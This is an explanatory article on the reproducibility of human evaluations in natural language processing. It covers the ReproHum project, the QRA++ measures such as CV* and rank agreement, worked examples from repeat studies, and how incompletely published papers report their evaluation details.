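# Reproducibility of human evaluation in natural language processing and the ReproHum project

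## What a human evaluation is and what it means to repeat one

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. In NLP, human evaluation means asking people to judge a system's output, such as a translation, a summary or a reply in a dialogue. For many NLP tasks, no formula can determine whether an output is good, because good outputs can take very different forms. Researchers therefore collect judgements from readers, average them, and report which system did best. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe human evaluation as the field's "litmus test" of quality.

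A second team that runs the same evaluation on the same outputs should get similar scores, or at least agree with the first team on which system is better. For a long time, hardly anyone checked whether this happened. Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) knew of only one published attempt to reproduce another team's human evaluation in natural language generation, the part of NLP that produces text, when they proposed a programme of such checks in *ReproGen*. ReproHum, a research project with some twenty partner laboratories, grew out of the same concern.

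### From outputs to a claim

Suppose a team has built a summariser, system A, and wants to show that it improves on an older system, B. The team adds a baseline, C, that copies the first three sentences of each article. It draws 40 news articles at random from a test set and runs all three systems on them, which gives 120 summaries. It then chooses a quality criterion, the property that people will judge. The team chooses informativeness, which it defines as how well a summary covers the main points of the article.

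Six student evaluators each read a page of instructions with two worked examples, then open a web form that shows an article, one summary beneath it, and five buttons from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The summaries appear in random order without the names of the systems. Each student rates 60 summaries, which gives the team 360 ratings in total and three for each summary, for example 4, 4 and 2.

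Averaging the 120 ratings for each system gives 3.9 for A, 3.6 for B and 2.8 for C. The team prints these numbers in a table, perhaps with a significance test (a calculation of how likely chance would be to produce such a gap), and writes in the abstract that A outperforms B on informativeness. A's lead over B would have disappeared if the students had scored A one point lower in 36 of the 120 ratings.

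To repeat this study, a researcher needs details that the table of averages leaves out, including who the students were, what the instructions said, whether anybody practised first, and how many people rated each summary. Belz, Thomson and colleagues listed 22 properties for describing such evaluations, ranging from the dataset to whether evaluators had to prove they were native speakers or only say so.

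ReproHum's researchers use "experiment" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the assessment of one set of systems on one criterion and one dataset. If the students had also rated fluency, the paper would contain two experiments, and one might give similar results when repeated while the other did not.

### Kinds of judgement

The students in the example gave direct ratings, which ReproHum's papers often call absolute evaluation. They scored one output at a time on a scale, without comparing it with another. In a relative judgement, the evaluator sees several outputs together and chooses between them or ranks them. The type of judgement changes what counts as an item, the thing an evaluator judges at one time. The team had 120 items with direct rating. It would have had 40 if it had shown A's and B's summaries of each article side by side and asked which was more informative.

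*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes published evaluations that score outputs individually and relative evaluations that compare them. Yao and colleagues had evaluators score the readability of question-and-answer pairs for children's stories from 1 to 5. Reif and colleagues had evaluators use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning. In the relative evaluations, Hosking and Lapata showed evaluators two paraphrases and asked which was closer in meaning to the original sentence, and Bai and colleagues asked for the best and worst of four summaries. Bai and colleagues' score for a system is the share of times it was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst, so it can be negative.

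A strict panel gives every system a lower direct rating than a lenient panel would, even if both would rank the systems in the same order. Relative judgements avoid this problem, but if four summaries are all bad, one is still ranked best, and the score doesn't show that they were all bad.

Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic evaluation. An intrinsic evaluation assesses the text itself, such as its fluency, its accuracy or how well it matches the input. An extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect on the people who use it. The summarisation team could have given A's summaries to one group of readers and B's to another, and counted how many questions about the articles each group answered correctly. Few teams seem to do this. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) examined 28 experiments in detail and found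 that 26 were intrinsic and relied on evaluators' subjective opinion; 20 of the 28 used direct rating. The sample was not random, since it depended on which authors answered their email, but it suggests that research on repeating human evaluations will mostly examine whether opinions about texts can be reproduced.

### Why doubt about human judgements spreads

Human evaluation takes time and money, so researchers use automatic substitutes for much of their day-to-day work. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference text. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), scores from these metrics often correlate only weakly with human judgement on complex or creative tasks. A more recent substitute is the LLM judge, a large language model that researchers prompt to judge outputs as a human evaluator would.

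To justify either substitute, researchers usually collect human judgements on a set of outputs, apply the metric or the judge to the same outputs, and see how well the two agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a two-step test for this. An LLM judge must first reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with human annotators' consensus scores. Its chance-corrected agreement with individual annotators must then be within one standard deviation of the annotators' average agreement with each other, which was 0.801.

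Such a test uses human scores as the standard, but those scores can be unreliable. In *Missing Information*, Belz and colleagues argue that if nobody knows how reproducible human evaluations are, nobody knows how reliable they are, or how reliable the automatic methods validated against them are. A judge might correlate at 0.82 with one panel and only 0.76 with the next, so whether it passed would depend on whom the researchers recruited.

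The dependence has grown as LLM judges have spread, because researchers increasingly run human evaluations to check the judges (*Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 2026). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgement is too unreliable to serve as the standard at all, partly because evaluators defer to apparent authority and tend to overlook misinformation. Even so, agreement with people remains the usual test of an LLM judge. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the judges' reliability varies with the dataset, the property being judged and the form of the human annotation.

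### Repeatability and reproducibility

ReproHum takes its two central terms from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of the science of measurement. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) explains them using the example of a torc, an ancient neck ring, in the British Museum. Museum records and new weighings gave seven values for its weight, ranging from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of that gap arose because conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991, but smaller differences remained. In 2021 the same person weighed the torc twice on a pocket scale, getting 87.47 and 87.37 grams, and twice on a bench scale, getting 88.1 grams both times.

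Repeatability is the closeness of values that come from measuring the same thing under the same conditions, like the two readings from the pocket scale. Reproducibility is the closeness of values when some conditions differ, as they do between the pocket scale and the bench scale. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, writes both in one formula:

R(M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ) := Precision(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ), where Mᵢ : (m, O, tᵢ, Cᵢ) ↦ vᵢ

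Each measurement Mᵢ takes an object O, a quantity m to measure, a time tᵢ and a set of conditions Cᵢ, and returns a value vᵢ. In the summarisation example, O is system A, m is the average informativeness rating, and the value is 3.9. The conditions include the articles, the instructions, the scale, and the number and type of evaluators. Repeatability is the special case of reproducibility, R, in which the conditions are identical in every run.

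Under this definition, reproducibility is a matter of degree, and the degree means little unless the conditions are recorded. There is no special reason to treat the first published result as the true one. Belz computes the degree from all the available results, including the original, because two repeats of the same study can produce very different results.

The definition can also be used to estimate the effect of a particular change. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline. Suppose scores vary by 8 per cent when nothing changes, and by 14 per cent when one team replaces the five-point scale with a seven-point one. The estimated effect of the new scale is the difference, 6 percentage points. Without the baseline, one would attribute all 14 per cent to the new scale.

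ReproHum's papers do not use these terms entirely consistently. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments*, Belz and colleagues call an experiment repeatable if someone could run it again with an identical design, and an evaluation reproducible if repeated runs give the same results or findings. A study that is repeatable in this sense may still have poor repeatability, because its scores can vary between runs even when everything needed to run it again is available.

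Other researchers define the terms differently. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", as Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, distinguish the terms by who runs the study and whose code and data they use. Cohen and colleagues, as summarised in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), distinguish repeating the process from obtaining the same result.

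| Usage | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Vocabulary of Metrology | Closeness of values under the same conditions | Closeness of values under different, stated conditions | No definition |
| Raff and colleagues | The original authors get the result again with their own code and data | Another team gets it with the authors' code and data | Another team gets it, or one consistent with it, using different code or data |
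| Cohen and colleagues | No definition given | Ability to obtain the same results | Ability to repeat the process |

Definitions based on code and data suit a program, which anyone can run again, but they don't fit a panel of readers well. Strictly speaking, the metrologists' "same conditions" doesn't fit well either, because it includes the same operators, and a repeat team can seldom recruit the original evaluators. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, had no access to the original participant pool. Even if the original evaluators could be recruited, they might remember some of the texts, and they would be more practised or more bored than the first time. In the ReproGen proposal, Belz and colleagues cite an experiment by Belz and Kow in which evaluators did exactly the same evaluation twice and, for some tasks and rating instruments, struggled to reproduce their own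 judgements.

ReproHum matches the number and type of evaluators and accepts that the individuals will differ. Its first plan even listed a change of evaluators under "repeatability conditions". This seems the only workable choice, but it means that the baseline for human evaluations includes variation between groups of evaluators.

### Three questions about a repeat

The word "reproducible" can hide three separate questions. Can anyone run the study again? If so, do the scores come out close to the first ones? And does the conclusion survive? The first is a matter of information, money and access, and researchers can often answer it without recruiting a single evaluator. The other two need a repeat, and their answers can diverge. Suppose two more teams rerun the summarisation study:

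| System | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the first repeat, every score drops by half a point or more, but A still leads B by 0.3 and C still comes last. Someone who only wanted to choose a summariser would call that a success. In the second repeat, every score is within 0.2 of the original, but B now beats A, so the claim in the abstract no longer holds. ReproHum therefore measures the two kinds of agreement separately, using a statistic called CV* for the spread of the scores and other statistics for the order of the systems. Cohen and colleagues similarly distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion.

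Inter-annotator agreement cannot be used to answer any of the three questions, although authors sometimes offer it as evidence of reliability. It measures how much the evaluators within one study agree. Six students from one seminar may agree closely because they share a teacher's idea of a good summary, while six crowdworkers may agree just as closely on a different idea. Conversely, individuals may disagree about many summaries even though the averages over a large panel would hardly change in a repeat. Belz and colleagues conclude that agreement between evaluators "falls far short" of showing that a repeat would produce similar results.

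Results can be repeatable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure. A scale that reads five grams heavy will give the same wrong weight every day. If the students rate the summaries for informativeness without reading the articles, they may reward smooth prose instead, and a second panel that skips the articles will probably do the same. The two sets of scores would agree well but would not measure informativeness. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws a related distinction in comparing locally run LLM judges with human ratings. Close agreement between an evaluation and its repeat does not establish that the evaluation was sound. Poor agreement does show that something is unstable, though the cause may be missing detail about the original, a flaw in its design, or a criterion that people find too hard to judge.

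### ReproHum and its shared tasks

ReproHum set out to develop methods for testing the reproducibility of human evaluations and to apply them on a large scale. Its stated aims included more than 50 coordinated repeats of evaluations from the previous ten years. Anya Belz of Dublin City University and the University of Aberdeen led the project with Ehud Reiter of Aberdeen. Craig Thomson was the research assistant and Maja Popović an associated researcher. The project's team page lists 21 partner laboratories. Most are in universities, and the others include Google Research, the data company Dataminr and the travel company trivago. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, supported the project with a grant that ended in May 2024. Partner laboratories continued to publish repeats afterwards.

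The organisers wanted many laboratories because single repeats of unrelated studies cannot show why results differ. If one team repeats a study with five evaluators and another repeats a different study with fifty, any difference in outcome might come from the panel size, the task or the team. Belz and colleagues planned a controlled design in which two laboratories would repeat each selected experiment. The first round would change only the evaluators. The second would also change either their number or the difficulty of the task, and the third would change both. An experiment would move to the next round only if the results of its repeats were close enough. They had to revise this plan because too few papers were repeatable.

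A series of shared tasks ran alongside the project. In this format, which is common in NLP, organisers set a problem and research groups submit their results. REPROLANG had used it for reproduction in 2020, but only one of its 11 papers offered human scores to repeat. Reproducibility checklists at the large conferences covered results from automatic metrics but not those from human evaluators. The ReproGen proposal of that year aimed to fill this gap. Teams would repeat either a nominated evaluation, with help from its authors, or one of their own, and there would be no leaderboard.

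ReproGen ran in 2021 and 2022 and continued as ReproNLP in 2023, 2024 and 2025. By 2025 the series depended on ReproHum, which had developed alongside it. Anyone could still submit a repeat of any earlier work that year, but nobody did, and all eight submissions came from ReproHum partners. Belz and colleagues called the 2025 edition "likely the last" in their overview of it. No further edition or final report on ReproHum appears to have followed by December 2026. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, announced a reproducibility challenge for 2026, but it is for robustness checks on published NLP findings, such as stronger baselines and tests on new datasets, and does not single out human evaluation.

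## How the agreement between two studies is calculated

Researchers who repeated a published evaluation used to decide for themselves what counted as success. Belz designed QRA++ (Extended Quantified Reproducibility Assessment) to replace their separate criteria with a fixed set of measures, so that readers can compare the outcomes of different repeats. QRA++ extends an earlier method for single scores, which Belz, Popovic and Mille tested on 18 combinations of system and evaluation measure in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*. ReproHum asks its partner laboratories to report QRA++ results for every repeat. *RecourseBench* (2026) applies the framework outside language processing, to methods for telling people what they would have to change to get a different decision from an algorithm.

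### Four kinds of result

QRA++ distinguishes four types of result and has separate measures for each. The examples below come from the summarisation study described earlier.

| Type | Result | Example | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A single score | System A's mean rating of 3.9 | CV* |
| II | A set of scores | The mean ratings of A, B and C | Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and W |
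| III | Labels attached to texts | "Error" or "no error" for each summary | Cohen's or Fleiss's κ, Krippendorff's α |
| IV | A finding about systems | A is better than B | Rank agreement, P |

Pearson's r compares two sets of scores. It is 1 when the scores from one study, plotted against those from the other, fall on a rising straight line, so it is still 1 if the second study rates every system half a point lower. Spearman's ρ applies the same calculation to the systems' ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that both studies put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings.

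For labels, QRA++ treats each study's labels as the work of a single rater and measures how well the two raters agree. Belz's overview lists Fleiss's κ, but the detailed explanation gives Cohen's κ for two studies and Krippendorff's α for more. All three correct for chance agreement. Suppose two studies each mark 30 of 100 summaries as containing an error, and their labels match on 80. If each had marked 30 at random, they would have agreed on 58 on average, so κ is (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.52. The totals alone, 30 per cent in both studies, would have suggested perfect agreement. Belz and colleagues' overview of the 2025 repeats contains no such comparison. Most of the experiments produced no labels of this kind, and the organisers lacked the original annotations for some of the others.

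*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes agreement on findings as the share of a paper's findings that the repeat study confirms. It counts only findings about the order of two systems, so that results from different papers are comparable. The measure, P, is the number of system pairs that both studies put in the same order, divided by the total number of system pairs. With three or more studies, the count covers every pair of studies.

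Belz recommends reading these measures one quality criterion at a time. In one repeated evaluation involving news headlines, mean CV* (lower is better) was 10.46 for social acceptability and 44.83 for overall quality, so the study-wide average of 27.65 is far from both. The repeat also reversed the ranking of all three systems on overall quality.

### Calculating CV*

CV* expresses the spread of two or more scores as a percentage of their mean. Belz (2022), in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, took it from laboratory science, where researchers usually report precision as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient has no unit, so it can be used for ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100 alike. The asterisk stands for two small-sample corrections, which matter because most evaluations have only one or two repeats:

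CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|, where s* = s / c₄(n)

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean and s is their sample standard deviation. In small samples s tends to be too low, and dividing by c₄(n) corrects this if the scores are normally distributed. The factor is 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three. The general formula is c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

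Yao and colleagues' readability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, provide a worked example. Five evaluators judged question-and-answer pairs from the authors' new system, from an older system called PAQ, and from people. Braun (2025), in *ReproHum #0031-01*, repeated the readability ratings with five new evaluators. The human-written pairs averaged 4.95 in the original and 4.38 in the repeat, and CV* for these two scores takes six steps:

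1. Shift the scale so that it starts at zero. The lowest rating is 1, so subtract 1 from each score, which gives 3.95 and 3.38.
2. Take the mean, 3.665.
3. Take the sample standard deviation. Each score is 0.285 from the mean, so s = √(0.285² + 0.285²) = 0.403.
4. Divide by 0.798, which gives 0.505.
5. Divide by the mean, which gives 0.138.
6. Multiply by 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, and then by 100. Without rounding along the way, the result is 15.51.

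For two scores, CV* is 99.7 times the gap between them divided by their mean, because their standard deviation is always the gap divided by √2 and the two corrections almost cancel out the √2. In the example, the gap of 0.57 is 15.55 per cent of the mean, 3.665. A CV* of 20 means that two scores, measured from the bottom of the scale, differ by about a fifth of their mean. This formula doesn't work for three or more scores, and Belz and colleagues list two-study and three-study values separately because they are not directly comparable.

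### Lower scores in the same order

Braun's study was the second repeat of this evaluation. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and Dinu had already run it with five undergraduates (*Once Upon a Replication*, 2024). Braun recruited NLP researchers and doctoral students, who were closer to the original panel of three NLP experts and two education experts.

| Pairs from | Original | Florescu and colleagues | CV* | Braun | CV* |
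|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 5.24 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| PAQ | 4.08 | 4.17 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 35.91 |
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 4.38 | 15.51 |

Braun's scores give a mean CV* of 25.85, which ReproHum's organisers class as medium. But all three pairs of systems are in the same order as in the original study, so P is 1, and Pearson's r is 0.99. The new panel scored every system lower, by 0.57 to 0.94 points, but the new system's lead over PAQ hardly changed, from 0.63 points in the original to 0.71 in the repeat. Braun suggests that the ratings may have been lower because the criterion and the scale were vaguely defined, because the panel had no education experts, or because ChatGPT had led people to expect more of machine-written text by 2024.

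The panel that was less similar to the original panel gave scores closer to the original scores. Each panel had five people, so this may just be due to chance in who took part.

Repeats of August and colleagues' evaluation of scientific definitions show the same pattern. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found lower fluency scores than the original but comparable relative results. The original, this repeat and one other have a mean CV* of 26.87, and all three studies ranked the three systems in the same order.

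Belz and colleagues report that they have never seen the opposite, an excellent mean CV* with very poor rank agreement, and say this is to be expected. Whether it holds depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. In the second repeat of the summarisation study, A and B swapped ranks even though their mean CV* is only about 7, so P for those two systems is 0.

### A closer order and a worse CV*

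For an evaluation by Gu and colleagues, which of two repeats agrees better with the original depends on the measure used. Evaluators compared two summaries of each medical article, one from Gu and colleagues' system, MemSum, and one from an older system, NeuSum. They ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2, or both 1 if the summaries were identical. A system's score is its average rank, so lower is better. Mille and Lorandi repeated the evaluation in Dublin, and Junker repeated it in Bielefeld (*ReproHum #0729-04*, 2025).

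| | Original | Mille and Lorandi | Junker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemSum, average rank | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| NeuSum, average rank | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Mean CV* against the original | – | 43.46 | 23.25 |
| P against the original | – | 1 | 0 |

Mille and Lorandi's repeat confirms that MemSum is better, while Junker's puts NeuSum slightly ahead, yet the CV* of Mille and Lorandi's repeat is almost twice as high. This is partly because the scores are small once the scale starts at zero, between 0.27 and 0.57, and dividing by a small mean inflates CV*. MemSum's average fell by exactly 0.11 in one repeat, giving a CV* of 33.7, and rose by exactly 0.11 in the other, giving 25.2. The two values differ only because the mean is lower in the first case.

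Ties seem to explain much of the rest. The two ranks add up to 3 in an untied comparison and 2 in a tied one. The two systems' average ranks add up to 2.95 in the original and in Junker's repeat, but to only 2.60 in Mille and Lorandi's. This implies that about 5 per cent of comparisons were tied in the first two studies and about 40 per cent in the third, perhaps because a two-against-two split among the four evaluators counted as a tie. With ties excluded, MemSum won 60 per cent of comparisons in the original, about 55 per cent in Mille and Lorandi's repeat and 48 per cent in Junker's. By that count, the repeat that kept the original order also came closer to the original result.

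### What else changes CV*

The same gap between two scores produces a larger CV* near the bottom of a scale than near the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, two scores 0.3 apart give a CV* of about 8.5 if they average 4.5, and about 30 if they average 2. Scores for weak systems will therefore tend to look less reproducible than scores for strong ones, even if evaluators are equally consistent about both.

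CV* also depends on where the scale starts, so Belz requires shifting it to start at zero. Florescu and colleagues skipped that step and published values of 4.10, 2.18 and 4.95 for readability. The table of their results above uses shifted scores. Braun compares their unshifted values with his own shifted ones, which makes the comparison slightly inaccurate, but Florescu and colleagues' scores are much closer to the original with or without the shift. Without it, Braun's mean CV* would have been 19.4 instead of 25.85.

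The shift matters most for scales that include negative numbers. Bai and colleagues scored summarisers from −1 to 1, and one system got 0.06 in the original study and 0.08 in the repeat. Its published CV* is 2.05. Without the shift, it would have been about 28, and scores of −0.02 and 0.02 would have required dividing by zero.

Even with the shift, CV* can depend on which way round a result is reported. In another experiment by August and colleagues, evaluators found factual errors in 16 per cent of one system's definitions in the original and 57 per cent in the repeat, which gives a CV* of 111.99. Reporting the share of definitions without errors, 84 and 43 per cent, would have given 64.4 for the same judgements. Reversing Gu and colleagues' ranks, so that higher is better, would cut Mille and Lorandi's mean CV* from 43.46 to 29.9 and move it from "poor" to "medium" in ReproHum's classification.

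CV* still works reasonably well for comparing repeats that use the same scale and have similar average scores. It is much less reliable for comparing a five-point rating with an error count, or a study of good systems with a study of bad ones.

### Rank agreement and chance

P is easier to interpret than CV*, but most evaluations compare too few systems for it to mean much. With two systems there is only one pair, so P between two studies is either 0 or 1, and a repeat that ordered the systems by tossing a coin would match the original half the time. With more systems, a complete match is less likely to happen by luck:

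| Systems | Pairs | Chance that a random order matches completely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 in 720 |

Braun's complete match on three systems would therefore happen by chance one time in six. A random order of three systems gets at least two of the three pairs right half the time, so a P of 0.67 is hardly evidence of agreement beyond chance. Random ordering gives an average P of 0.5 for any number of systems, so a P of 0.4 for six systems is slightly worse than chance.

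When there are no ties, τ equals 2P − 1, so for two studies the two statistics give the same information. The two differ when there are ties. P counts a pair of systems as a disagreement if their scores are equal in one study but not in the other. In the headline evaluation, P for social acceptability was 0.67 and τ was 0.816. With three systems, that combination is possible only if one study had a tie and no pair changed places. A tie can also reduce P to 0. August and colleagues also reported error rates under a looser rule, which counted a definition as wrong if either of two evaluators found an error. Under that rule, all three systems had an error rate of 78 per cent in the repeat. P was 0, as it would have been if the repeat had reversed the whole order, and the correlations were undefined.

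P also does not account for the size of a difference. A reversal between systems 0.01 apart counts as much as one between systems a full point apart.

### Good, medium and poor

For human evaluations, Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They chose these bands after collecting values from several years of shared tasks. In the QRA++ paper, published the same year, Belz put the upper limit of "good" at about 12 for human evaluations and about 1 for automatic metrics. Those limits assume that both studies evaluate identical outputs under the same conditions.

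The bands therefore show how a repeat compares with other repeats in NLP, but not whether the agreement is good enough for a particular purpose. Other fields have very different norms. Belz cites coefficients below 10 per cent for tests on enzymes, 20 to 50 per cent for tests on cells and living organisms, and over 300 per cent for measurements of virus concentration.

For two scores that average 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a "good" CV* means a gap of up to about 0.3 points, and a "medium" one means a gap of up to about 0.9. Yao and colleagues' system led PAQ by 0.63. A score can therefore change by more than the lead that a paper was written to report and still have a medium CV*. A medium CV* can also result from a general drop in scores that leaves the lead intact, as in Braun's repeat.

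### What significance tests and confidence intervals would add

CV*, the correlations and P are all calculated from published averages as if these were exact. They don't account for how many people or texts each average is based on, so they can't distinguish a real change from sampling noise.

In both Yao and colleagues' original study and Braun's repeat, the new system's lead over PAQ was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The published standard deviations and roughly 240 ratings per system are also enough to calculate a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of leads compatible with the data. It runs from about 0.46 to 0.80 points in the original and from about 0.46 to 0.96 in the repeat. These intervals largely overlap, which is much better evidence of agreement than finding three pairs of systems in the same order. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because only five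 people produced the ratings in each study and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

P counts Gu and colleagues' finding on overall quality as not reproduced, but the same approach shows that the original evidence for it was weak. MemSum's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). MemSum won 60 per cent of some 60 untied comparisons, which gives an interval from about 48 to 72 per cent. That range includes an even split, and Junker's 48 per cent falls just inside it. None of Junker's four evaluators had a significant preference either. As Junker points out, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences for more than half of the articles, so they often differed little.

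*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) builds this distinction into a measure. Stable ranking probability is the share of study pairs in which every difference that was significant in the first study has the same direction in the second. A reversal like the one in Junker's repeat would not lower an evaluation method's score, because the original difference was not significant. However, calculating the measure requires the individual ratings or a reported significance test, and many older papers provide neither.

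Checking whether both studies reached significance is a poor way to measure agreement. Two studies with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide almost the same evidence, and a repeat with fewer evaluators may miss a real difference. Tests on the correlations also have little power. Braun's r of 0.9856 has a p-value of 0.108, because with only three systems r must exceed 0.997 to be significant.

CV* is also very uncertain when it comes from two scores. Belz included confidence intervals and standard errors in the first version of the method, but the overview of the 2025 repeats gives CV* without them. By Belz's formula, the standard error of s* is about 71 per cent of s* for two scores and 50 per cent for three. The CV* of 15.51 in the worked example would thus have a standard error of about 11, even ignoring the uncertainty in the mean, so one repeat is not enough to tell whether an evaluation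 belongs in the good band or the medium one.

More repeats would help, but they are expensive. *ReproBridge* (2026), a project on reproducing machine-learning results, has five people separately reproduce a result and uses their values to estimate the average and the normal variation around it. The test for a new result then allows for uncertainty in that average as well as variation in the new value. No human evaluation in ReproHum's 2025 overview has more than two repeats, so a comparable test isn't yet practical there.

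### Matching the measure to the claim

Which measure matters depends on what the original paper claimed.

| Claim in the original paper | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A is better than B | The direction and size of A's lead, with confidence intervals |
| These systems rank in this order | P or τ, read against the number of systems |
| Readers give A 4.7 out of 5 | The two averages in scale points, and CV* |
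| A scores above the middle of the scale | Whether A's average is still above the middle |
| These particular outputs contain errors | κ or α on the individual labels |

Most papers that introduce a system make the first kind of claim, and a high CV* is not necessarily a problem for them. Yao and colleagues also pointed out that their system scored above 3. This was still true in Braun's repeat, where the system averaged 3.85, but a drop of 0.86 would have put a system that started at 3.8 below 3.

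Absolute scores matter more when researchers compare numbers from different papers. Suppose one team publishes a readability score of 4.1 and another team, with its own panel, publishes 4.4. The score for Yao and colleagues' system fell by almost three times that difference when only the panel and some details of the instructions changed. Belz points out that if scores for the same system vary more between repeats than the improvement a new paper reports, nobody can tell whether the new method caused the improvement. Having the same evaluators score both systems avoids much of this problem, because a strict panel will usually be strict with both.

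## What published papers leave out

A team repeating a human evaluation normally starts from the published paper. Several groups have surveyed such papers and counted which details authors provide. Their figures vary a good deal, mostly because they counted different things, but none found that authors typically describe an evaluation in full.

### One name, several qualities

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, screened all 578 papers from the main specialist conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019. They found human evaluations in 165 papers and split them into 478 assessments, each of a single criterion. The papers used 204 different names for these criteria. Howcroft and colleagues used the definitions, the questions put to evaluators and whatever else each paper contained to group the assessments that seemed to measure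 the same thing, which left 71 distinct criteria.

Authors often used the same name for different qualities. Papers that evaluated "fluency" used the word in 15 senses. Some authors meant grammaticality, some readability, some how human-like the text was, and some a combination of qualities. "Readability" had 10 meanings and "coherence" had eight. Authors also used different names for the same quality. "Correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" and "clarity" could all mean that the content of an output was correct given its input.

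A criterion is underspecified when readers can't tell what the evaluators had to judge. Suppose the summarisation study had also included scores for "fluency" with no further explanation. A repeat team would have to decide whether to ask if the sentences are grammatical, if the summary reads smoothly, or if a person could have written it. The choice could change the ranking, because system A might write grammatical sentences that don't connect, while system B makes small grammatical slips in summaries that read well. If the original study ranked A first and the repeat ranked B first, nobody could tell whether the original finding was unreliable or the new evaluators had answered a different question.

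A definition or the exact question would usually make clear what was assessed. But authors gave no definition for 279 of the 478 assessments, no question for 311, and no name for 98. Of the questions they did print, 50 combined two or more criteria, such as grammaticality and readability, so one evaluator may mark a text down for its grammar while another cares mainly about how easy it is to read.

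The groupings are rough. In a test on ten papers, nine annotators assigned the criteria independently, and their agreement was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's α, little better than chance. The five who agreed best with the others reached 0.25. Howcroft and colleagues revised their guidelines once more before the final round but reported no further test, so the exact counts of 71 criteria and 15 meanings deserve little weight. Agreement was low partly because annotators could assign several criteria to one name, which made an exact match harder, and partly because the papers were unclear. The annotators, though researchers in the field, often struggled to work out from a paper what the evaluators had judged.

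Research on chatbots had the same problem. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria and notes that nearly half the uses of "fluency" actually referred to grammaticality or naturalness. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, still describe misleading names as an obstacle to comparing evaluations and propose a standard set.

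### Seven details out of twenty

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* contains the most detailed recent count of what papers report. Five coders checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details about their human evaluations. The papers were on generating longer texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. Not every detail applies to every study, so the researchers expected most papers to give 15 or 16. The median paper gave 7, only five gave more than 13, and none gave all 20.

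| Detail | Papers that give it (%) |
|---|---|
| Criteria judged | 98 |
| Number of items judged | 85 |
| Number of evaluators | 77 |
| Any information on evaluators' background | 71 |
| Reason for choosing the criteria or procedure | 52 |
| Guidelines for evaluators | 52 |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46 |
| Where the authors recruited evaluators | 35 |
| How they resolved disagreements | 30 |
| Payment | 29 |
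| Image or code of the rating interface | 28 |
| Earlier work that supports the choice of criteria | 26 |
| Steps to ensure good judgements, such as training | 22 |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18 |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17 |
| Requirements for taking part | 14 |
| Ethics review | 11 |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | just under 10 |
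| Removal of unreliable data | 6 |
| Power analysis | 0 |

A power analysis calculates, before a study, how many judgements are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Nobody used one, so the numbers of evaluators and items must have come from habit, budget or earlier papers. Among the papers that gave these numbers, the medians were three evaluators and 170 items, but the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040.

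When a paper leaves out statistical measures, a repeat study can show less. The repeat team can calculate a confidence interval for the lead reported in the original study only if the authors release the individual ratings. This was possible for Yao and colleagues' system.

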